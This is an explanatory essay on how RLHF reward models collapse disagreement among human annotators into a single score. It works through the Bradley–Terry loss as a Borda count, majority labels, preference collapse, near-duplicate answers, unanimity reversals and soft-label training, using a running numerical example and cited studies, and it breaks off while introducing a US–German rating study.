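# Keeping human disagreement in reward models while keeping them scalable and transparent

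## How many people's judgments become one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their answers. Annotators, usually paid contractors, read two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the best one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) described RLHF as the primary way of fine-tuning large language models before release.

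Annotators often disagree about whether a blunt answer is rude or a political reply is slanted. Because the reward model gives each answer a single number, training has to combine these conflicting judgments. The standard method does this with a statistical formula, though hardly anyone chose that formula as a voting rule.

Researchers have since built methods and datasets that keep more of the disagreement. These can be compared by which differences between people each one keeps, how well each one scales to more people and prompts, and whether an outsider can tell whose judgments counted.

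### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of the standard method, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the model that came directly before ChatGPT. The team started from GPT-3, which was trained on internet text, and trained it further on answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last stage, which used no human judges, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

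A ranking is a set of comparisons, each one annotator's judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Someone who ranks nine answers supplies 36 comparisons, so a big dataset can come from few people. Those 36 comparisons are also far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled comparisons from such rankings together as separate training examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

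Suppose 100 annotators rank three answers to one prompt, A, B and C. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. We can use these rankings to calculate the vote share for each pair of answers, which is the fraction of annotators who prefer one to the other.

| Comparison | For | Against | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| B over C | 100 | 0 | 100% |
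| A over C | 55 | 45 | 55% |

Some methods need to know how much people like each answer as well as how they rank it. For those methods, the example assigns a utility of 1 to a first choice, 0.5 to a second and 0 to a third. These values are a convention for the example, since an ordinary comparison doesn't show how strongly people feel.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

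$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The function $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives about 88%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

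To find the scores, developers minimise a logistic loss over all the comparisons they have collected:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1+e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+)\,-\,r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y^-$ is the one the annotator rejected, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. Where annotators contradict each other, it moves the scores toward the compromise with the lowest total loss.

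For answers A and B taken alone, that compromise is easy to work out. With 55 comparisons pulling one way and 45 the other, the loss is lowest where $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.55, which happens at a gap of about 0.20. So on a single pair the vote share survives, stored as a distance between two scores. The reason for the split does not survive. A gap of 0.20 fits 100 people who are each close to indifferent and would pick A on 55 days out of 100. It fits equally well 55 people who firmly want A and 45 who firmly want B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard method assumes something like the indifferent crowd: it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one common truth. (With more answers and ample data, the fit ranks them as an old voting rule, the Borda count, would.)

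The language model in training goes by the name of policy, because one can view it as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Its training objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ gives to prompts from a collection $D$. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To compute KL divergence, take the ratio of the policy's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is reliable only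 for answers that resemble the ones people judged. Without it, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often produce nonsense that scores well.

The price of drift also determines how much a narrow lead is worth. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives A half the time and B half the time, and A leads by the 0.20 found above. With $\beta=1$ the trained policy gives A 55% of the time, the same as the vote share. With $\beta=0.1$ it gives A 88% of the time. The votes are identical in the two cases, and an engineering setting has made the difference. (Halpern and colleagues write the penalty with $\beta^{-1}$ in place of $\beta$, so in their formulas a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.)

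### How few people stood behind the data

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. In most of the papers on large language models, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model. Five people supplied half of the feedback in OpenAI's WebGPT project, and 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback in an Anthropic project. Only nine of 50 papers documented their workforce well, for example with a demographic breakdown.

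The Anthropic figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), where the wording is a little narrower than in later papers. To decide which crowdworkers to keep, the team identified the most prolific ones, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80% of the data, and checked the quality of their writing. The pool changed during the project, so the share in the finished dataset may differ. The paper also shows how early in the process variation can disappear. Annotators could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

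OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and chose them partly for their agreement with the researchers on a test task. Even so, any two of them agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that, because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. If only one of the 100 annotators in the example compares A with B, the dataset records a win for A or B but not the 55–45 split. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that repeated labels could show where contractors disagree, and that in those cases training towards the average preference may be the wrong goal.

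These counts describe past practice, and developers now have other sources of feedback. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that ChatGPT lets users in more than 190 countries rate its answers. These users far outnumber 40 contractors, but they are self-selected and probably skew young and well educated. A larger group also doesn't by itself preserve disagreement, since the same loss can reduce millions of conflicting ratings to one score.

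### Disagreement as information

The idea of preserving disagreement between annotators came from an older part of the field, in which people label text to train computers to classify it. Researchers there usually assumed that each item had one correct label and that annotators who chose another had made a mistake. Aroyo and Welty challenged that assumption in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They proposed having many people annotate the same sentence and treating the spread of their labels as a measure of the range of reasonable interpretations, which they called "crowd truth". In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), Dumitrache and colleagues developed the method further and identified two ways in which projects lose disagreement. Some hire too few annotators to capture the range of opinion, while others hire enough but then force a consensus by majority vote. InstructGPT,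 which used a single label per comparison, is a clear case of the first problem.

Aroyo and Welty claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and depends mostly on agreement, which is more than their method requires. A reader can reject that claim and still accept that many sentences, and many chatbot answers, have more than one reasonable reading. The more serious objection is that annotators get tired, hurry because they are paid by the item, or misread the question, and a method that keeps all variation also keeps their mistakes. Determining whether the 45 people who prefer B hold a view or were not paying attention requires more than one judgment from each of them.

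The older habit of treating human disagreement as technical noise has lasted among researchers. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) describe it as a "consensus trap" in their systematic review of data annotation research published at seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025.

González Barman and colleagues, who are philosophers of science, applied the argument to RLHF. They asked how developers could take minority viewpoints seriously instead of averaging them into a "pseudo consensus", and how a reward model could serve groups whose values conflict. Part of their answer is to have annotators judge from their own standpoint, liberal or conservative for instance, instead of asking each one to be balanced. The balance would come from having several standpoints in the data. They also suggest maintaining several reward functions at once. They ran no experiments, so their paper is best read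 as a statement of the problem and an agenda. Some of their proposals still require someone to decide whose judgments count. They would consider giving more weight to annotators with relevant expertise, and they would exclude racist or sexist values, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for where to draw the line.

### Variation, scalability and transparency

Variation here means the differences between annotators' judgments of the same answers, whatever their cause. Methods keep it at different levels of detail. A method might record only that 55% of people prefer A to B. A more detailed one might also record that the people who prefer B to A are the same ones who prefer C to A, and a still more detailed one might predict what a particular person would choose. A method can also keep variation in the reward model but lose it in the policy, as the calculation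 with $\beta=0.1$ showed.

A scalable method can handle more people, prompts and models without needing too many labels, especially from each person, or too much computing. It must also be accurate for people who gave no labels. InstructGPT needed relatively little computing, as the reinforcement-learning stage for its largest model used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from the answers people judged to new answers, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to everybody else. Developers have tested the last of these least rigorously. Ouyang and colleagues did use a separate group of annotators as a check, but recruited them through the same vendors as the original group.

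Transparency means that an outsider can tell which aggregation rule the developers used (the rule by which many judgments become one ranking, score or policy), whose judgments counted, and what the reward model rewards. Casper and colleagues list what companies should disclose to the public or to auditors, including how they selected annotators, what type of feedback they collected, which loss function they used, and how they modelled disagreement, for example as noise. If a company published all of this, outsiders might still not know what its reward model rewards. InstructGPT's loss function is public and fits on one line, but its reward model has six billion parameters, and nobody can tell from the loss function whether the model gives higher scores to long answers or polite ones.

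### Must the aims conflict?

Keeping more variation requires more judgments, and each one costs money. *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, the "alignment trilemma", that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse human values, computationally tractable and robust at once. Tractable means that the labels and computing required grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Robust means that the policy keeps an acceptable average value when someone poisons the data or when conditions change. The trilemma does not include transparency.

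Much depends on what they mean by representative. They count a policy $\pi$ as $\varepsilon$-representative if

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[V_h(\pi)\big]-\hat V(\pi)\,\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

where $V_h(\pi)$ is the value that person $h$ places on the policy, the expectation averages over the whole population, and $\hat V(\pi)$ is the estimate that developers derive from the reward model. The condition concerns an average and nothing else. Take a policy that always gives answer A. In the running example 55 people value it at 1 and 45 value it at 0, so its average value is 0.55. In a lukewarm population where all 100 people value it at 0.55, the average is the same. An estimate of 0.55 makes the policy perfectly representative of both populations, although in one of them 45 people get their last choice every time. A method can therefore meet the definition and erase every difference between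 people, which means that the trilemma, even if true, does not settle whether variation can survive at reasonable cost.

The support for the trilemma is also weaker than its wording suggests. Sahoo and colleagues claim a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of context, but they state the trilemma informally and support it with what they call "complexity sketches". They concede that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings. They estimate that true global representation requires 10 million to 100 million samples, which is far more than the simplest version of the task needs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 randomly chosen people who each report a value between 0 and 1 are enough to estimate the average value of one fixed policy to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population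 is. The exponential bound concerns the harder task of finding a good policy among very many, from comparisons alone and against an adversary. Their practical advice that developers should say which compromise they have made, and why, is sounder than their theorem.

Halpern and colleagues survey results on how many comparisons each annotator must supply for the data to reveal disagreement. If each annotator supplies only one, no amount of data can distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that splits evenly between strong and opposite preferences. With two comparisons from each annotator, and under mild conditions on how people's preferences relate to features of the answers, the data are enough to recover the whole distribution of types of people.

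The running example shows why a second comparison helps so much. Every annotator compares A with B and then A with C. If the 55% shares came from 100 similar people choosing almost at random, about 30 would pick A both times, about 20 would reject it both times, and the remaining 50 would pick it once. With the two real blocs, 55 pick A both times, 45 reject it both times, and none pick it just once. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so the cases can be distinguished only by linking each person's two answers. The theorems rest on simplified models of how people choose, so real annotators would probably have to make more than two comparisons each. But that means a modest number of extra labels per person, far from an exponential number. The dataset must also record which judgments came from the same person, and in 2023 Kirk and colleagues asked for this in the form of a pseudonymous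 annotator ID on every item of feedback.

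## What a single score does to disagreement

Developers usually train a reward model on all the comparisons pooled together, ignoring who made which, so annotators affect the scores only through the vote share on each pair of answers. In the running example, when the model is fitted to A and B alone, A scores 0.20 higher than B. Adding C puts B ahead of A by 0.53, even though C is nobody's first choice and nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

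### The Borda count inside the loss

The order flips because the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers as the Borda count does, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average vote share against the other candidates. A wins 55% of the votes against B and 55% against C, so it scores 0.55. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, which averages 0.725. C wins 45% against A and 0% against B, which averages 0.225.

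The proof takes an idealised case. There is one prompt with $m$ candidate answers, every pair gets equally many comparisons, the vote shares are exact, and each answer can take whatever score fits best. Write $p(y,z)$ for the vote share of $y$ over $z$. The loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{y\neq z} p(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

If $r(y)$ rises a little, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z\neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-p(y,z)\Big]$$

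At the lowest point this rate is zero for every answer, so

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z\neq y}p(y,z) = (m-1)\,\text{Borda}(y)$$

The fitted model therefore matches each answer's average win rate exactly. Adding $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides, as if $y$ had also tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_{z}\sigma(t-r(z))$ is the same function for every answer. Since $f$ always rises with $t$, ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

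Halpern and colleagues give a version of this proof and trace the identity behind it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Few developers choose the Borda count knowingly. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training on preferences brings it in even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views. The result matters most when each prompt has several candidate answers, as in InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine, because with only two, the Borda order is the same as the majority order.

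Solving the equations for the example gives scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The averages come out right and the individual pairs do not:

| Comparison | Actual vote share | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |

A's two predictions average 55%, as they must. But anyone who read the scores as a summary of opinion would wrongly conclude that most people prefer B to A.

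More data would not help, because three answers have only two independent gaps between their scores, and the gaps have to match three vote shares. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study this misfit in general. They split a reward model's excess loss, meaning the amount by which it falls short of a perfect predictor of vote shares, into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to tell some answers apart. The other comes from vote shares that no set of scores can reproduce. Their simplest case is a Condorcet cycle, in which two thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. Each share calls for a gap of about 0.69, so the three gaps should add up to 2.08. Yet the differences between scores around any loop add up to zero. (Nash learning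 avoids the problem by working from the pairwise shares without computing scores.)

Richer features shrink the first part of the loss but can enlarge the second, since they reveal more conflicts. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. The rise in loss beyond that number must come from how they restricted or trained the scores, because a model with more features can always reproduce the scores of a model with fewer, so the best possible fit never gets worse. But a bigger reward model still cannot make contradictory vote shares fit on one scale.

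### Majority labels change the winner

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this is common in prominent systems, and it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. The proof above shows why. Majority labels turn every share above one half into 1 and every share below it into 0, so an answer's average share becomes the fraction of its rivals that it beats. In the example A beats both rivals, B beats C, and C beats nobody, so A comes first. (Because A now wins every labelled comparison, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows. A penalty on large scores, or an early end to training, keeps the numbers finite.)

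A step that a technical report might call label cleaning therefore determines whether A or B wins. If B wins, 45 people get their first choice and 55 get their second, whereas if A wins, 55 get their first choice and 45 get their last. Majority labels also treat a 55–45 split the same as a 95–5 split. Training on the vote shares would avoid this loss of information.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use a similar example to argue against the Borda count. Two people rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of three of the five, but red wins with seven pairwise votes to blue's six. They find this result counterintuitive, but it looks better to the other two people, who rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. The votes alone cannot settle which colour the group should get, so a developer whose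 loss contains a voting rule is making that choice, even without noticing the rule.

### What optimisation does to a small lead

Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C a third of the time each. With the penalty strength $\beta$ at 1, training on the fitted scores produces a policy that gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. With the same scores and $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives B 99.5% of the time and A, the first choice of 55 people out of 100, about 0.5%.

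*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and proposes a different penalty, meant to make the policy's probabilities match people's preferences. Optimisation amplifies the reward model's ranking, whichever rule produced it. In the example, the policy collapses onto an answer that loses its direct vote against A, even though discussions of collapse often describe it as the majority crowding out the minority.

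Weaker optimisation preserves more of the spread, but at $\beta=1$ the policy gives C about one time in eight, even though all 100 annotators prefer B to C. The same penalty strength applies to every gap between scores, so a developer cannot use it to keep both sides of a real disagreement while dropping an answer that nobody defends.

### Nine wordings of one answer

The Borda score is an average over the candidates, so it depends on which candidates are included. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose the candidates are nine wordings of A, along with B and C, and people are indifferent between the wordings. Each wording of A ties with the other eight and wins 55% of comparisons with B and with C, averaging 0.51. B wins 45% of comparisons with each wording of A and 100% with C, averaging 0.505. A has overtaken B even though nobody's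 preferences have changed. With eight wordings, the two would have tied.

With the duplicates added, the new fit scores B about 0.02 below A. If the starting model still gives A, B and C, in any wording, a third of the time each, then at $\beta=0.1$ the trained policy gives A in some wording 54% of the time and B 45%, down from 99.5% before the duplicates were added. An outsider who knew the loss function and every vote share between A, B and C would still need a list of the candidates to work out the result.

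Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit has this weakness and offer a repair. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together, and give each candidate $y$ a weight $w(y)$ equal to the fraction of the space that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other candidate. Crowded candidates get small weights. The loss becomes

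$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y,z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where the last term, with a small positive $\lambda$, keeps the scores finite. The fit then ranks answers by their weighted average vote share. If the nine wordings of A together hold the third of the space that A held alone, their votes count as much as one answer's, and B returns to first place. Procaccia and colleagues also work an example on a unit square. Three candidates at the corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at $(0.9,1)$ changes the first two only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the original and its copy divide the rest.

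Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted fit on text by having GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, the standard fit gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance. After near-duplicates were added, it gave the highest average to those about art. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards both times. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often duplicates distort real datasets.

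The repair depends on the assumption that an annotator's liking for two answers differs by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Synonyms should satisfy this easily, but two descriptions of a drug dose that differ by one digit might not, if the software that places answers in the space puts them side by side. Someone also has to choose that software, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space, and all of these choices affect the weights. For the Paris test, the space was a cube with as many dimensions as the text embeddings, and most of that cube presumably corresponds to no sensible answer. A developer who uses the weighted loss should therefore publish the measure of similarity along with the votes.

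### Overruling every annotator

The calculations so far let each answer have its own score. The fit then never reverses a unanimous preference, because an answer that everybody ranks above another also does at least as well against every other candidate. A real reward model computes scores from shared parameters, which lets it score answers that nobody has judged. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that sharing parameters can break this guarantee in linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of its features, using learned weights. For Bradley–Terry and a wide class of other convex losses, they constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one answer but the fitted model scores the other higher.

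Their counterexample is easier to follow with labels on the features and numbers on the votes. Suppose the features are length and politeness, and there are three answers: P with length 2 and politeness 1, Q with length 1 and politeness 1, and R with 0 for both. Of 100 annotators, 55 like length and politeness equally, so they rank the answers P, Q, R. The other 45 want short answers and don't care about politeness, so they rank them R, Q, P. The longer answer wins every pair with 55% of the vote. The loss is lowest when the scores are evenly spaced, which happens with a weight of 0.13 on length and zero on politeness.

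We now add a near-copy of each answer. Each copy is 0.001 shorter than its original, and the copy of R is also 0.002 more polite. All 100 annotators prefer this copy to R, the first group because the added politeness more than makes up for the shorter length, and the second because it is shorter. The new comparisons between near-identical answers barely affect the loss, so the weights hardly change. The model still rewards length, and it scores the copy of R below R.

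Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the overall size of the weights. Where annotators disagree, the loss penalises a large reward gap in either direction, which keeps the weights small. The fit then favours comparisons that are common or involve big differences in features, and it can reverse a unanimous preference between similar answers. The paper also shows that the same reversal can happen in more flexible models. Some set of answers and annotators produces it for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters.

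These are worst cases, and in the example the reversed gap is about 0.0001, far too small for a user to notice. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, looked for reversals in real data. They used 2,710 votes. In each vote, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic under discussion. The researchers sampled 500 votes at a time, represented the statements by 768 features, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. It reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed.

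Most of this damage could be avoided without changing the features. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted another linear reward to the same features with a method that directly penalizes each unanimous or majority preference the model misses, and it reversed only 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the majority ones. Much of the damage therefore came from the loss. However, they evaluated both methods on the same votes used to fit them, so the figures do not show which would do better on new statements. Companies also usually adjust the whole network during training, whereas this experiment kept the features fixed.

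Majority labels solve only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues show that training a linear model on them recovers the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the features can express it. They also prove that no linear rule can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences if it uses only the direction of each majority. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the answer with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put there. The rule never places an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. It guarantees both the majority's ranking, under the same conditions, and respect for unanimous preferences, but it requires solving a series of optimisation problems whose number grows with the square of the number of answers. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data instead. In an idealised setting, where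 the differences between compared answers point evenly in all directions and have equal size, they recover unanimity for linear rewards under suitable assumptions, but the resulting ranking can still disagree with the majority.

### How strongly people care

Under the utilities assigned to the running example, the average value of an answer equals its Borda score (0.725 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C) because the steps between first, second and third choice are equal. If B disappointed the 55 people who rank it second nearly as much as C does, it might be worth 0.1 to them instead of 0.5. They would still rank the answers A, B, C, and every vote share would stay the same, but B's average value would fall to 0.505, below A's. A has the higher average whenever B is worth less than about 0.18 to those 55 people, and we could not learn from any number of these comparisons whether it is.

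When a single annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, noise in their choices helps reveal the gap between their scores for two answers, because someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B. This fails when votes from different people are pooled. Procaccia and colleagues show that for two annotators and two answers, any method that learns from pooled vote shares can miss the average of the annotators' true scores by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited data. This happens because the function $\sigma$ is nearly flat at its ends. A person with a gap of 10 and a person with a gap of 1,000 each pick their preferred answer practically every time, but the second person's scores affect the average far more.

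Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to protect people from bad outcomes, and so multiplies utilities instead of adding them, would choose the first answer. This developer cannot tell from pooled votes that the second answer divides people, which is one more reason to ask each person for more than one comparison. Researchers have also tried to infer how strongly annotators feel from how long they take to answer, which requires no extra labels.

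### What annotators disagree about

Whether this matters depends on how much real disagreement the data contain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same answers, mostly to requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators scoring both answers in each pair from 1 to 5. Leaving out cases where everybody had at most a slight preference, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators favored opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

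They sorted the causes into ten types in four classes. The first class has one type, prompts that allow more than one reading. When a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, for instance, one answer introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. The second class, style, has four: length, format, technical level and aesthetic taste. Another four concern refusals, including cases where both answers refuse in different ways. The last class is errors. Length was the most common cause among the types of style, playing a part in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors played a part in 14% and 24%. (A pair could have several causes.)

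Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Classifying the disagreements required judgment, and when three of them labelled the same pairs independently, they agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A visible difference in length also does not prove that a particular annotator was paying attention. Even so, errors account for too little of the disagreement to support the usual assumption that dissent is noise.

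They then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 unseen pairs. A good model would score two answers further apart when people agree than when they don't. One model, trained on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, put an average of 1.57 points between the answers when annotators agreed, 1.22 on contested pairs, 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie. The gap was therefore a little smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones, but it was larger for strong disagreements than for contested pairs overall.

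Aggregated labels hide dissent, but that doesn't explain this result, because Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they trained on every annotator's label separately. The gap shrank on agreed and contested pairs alike, falling from 1.57 to 0.68 on agreed HelpSteer2 pairs, so contested pairs still looked much like agreed ones. The Bradley–Terry models showed the same pattern.

The problem extends to testing, where developers often have one language model judge another's answers. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges also pick clear winners where people are split. A model can lose marks for asking a user to clarify an ambiguous request, or for refusing an unsafe one, even when many people would have supported that choice.

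### The case for one score

The Borda count is defensible because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. B is widely acceptable, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. That makes B a sensible choice for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answer without any information about them. The standard objection is that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones. How much this matters depends on the task, since blandness does much more harm in a poem than in a reply about train times, where it does little.

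A single score also needs few labels. If developers choose annotators at random, one judgment per comparison is enough in principle, because the judgments average out to the vote shares that determine the fit. The reward model needs no information about the user, so it applies to new people without further labels. Where people agree, a single score discards little. If all 100 annotators ranked A first, B second and C third, the Borda count and the Copeland rule would give the same order. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators did not clearly diverge on 61% of MultiPref pairs and 76% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

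None of this helps with the remaining pairs unless someone can identify them. The individual votes would show which they are, but the scores don't, and developers often keep the votes private. HelpSteer2's original release contained only aggregated labels and left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Outsiders could not compare a reward model with the individual votes until Zhang and colleagues published them with the help of the dataset's creators.

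## Training on the split of votes instead of the majority

When several annotators have judged the same two answers, developers can train on the vote share instead of the winner. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of voting theory applied to AI, describes two common ways to turn conflicting annotations into one training target. A hard label records only the winner, while a soft label is a distribution over the options. For a pair of answers, the soft label is just the vote share. In the running example, the majority's hard label for A against B is 1 and the soft label is 0.55.

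### What a soft label changes

Let $p$ be the label and $\Delta = r(A)-r(B)$ the lead of A over B. The loss on this pair is

$$\ell(\Delta) = -\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $p=0.55$, this is the usual logistic loss averaged over the 100 votes. A soft label therefore has the same effect as entering every vote as a separate comparison, except that separate entries give more weight to pairs with more votes.

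The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$. Suppose 55% of people prefer A, but the model gives A a lead of $\Delta=2$, so it predicts that 88% do. With the soft label ($p=0.55$) the derivative is 0.33, so training shrinks the lead until it reaches 0.20. With the hard label ($p=1$) it is −0.12, so training widens the lead, however wide it already is. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that the soft-label loss equals the KL divergence between the human split and the model's prediction plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. For a 55–45 split the constant is 0.69, so the loss stays high on contested pairs even when the model predicts the split exactly.

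The difference carries over to the policy. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, a policy trained with the soft label's lead of 0.20 gives A 55% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 88% at $\beta=0.1$. If training on the hard label stops at a lead of 3, the policy gives A 95% and practically 100% of the time. Even with soft labels, the policy needs a strong KL penalty to keep B in use.

Real datasets have only a few votes per pair. Three annotators drawn at random from the 100 will all choose the same answer about a quarter of the time, which makes the soft label 0 or 1. These errors average out over many similar pairs because the expected vote share is still 55%. Adding annotators makes soft labels more precise, but it makes majority labels more biased. A majority of three picks A 58% of the time, and a majority of all 100 always does.

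### The US–German study

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI-26), Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ways of handling disagreement, using ratings they collected from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, an average of 3.1 raters per response, for about $6,000 in payments. The responses came from a small open model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some toxic text.

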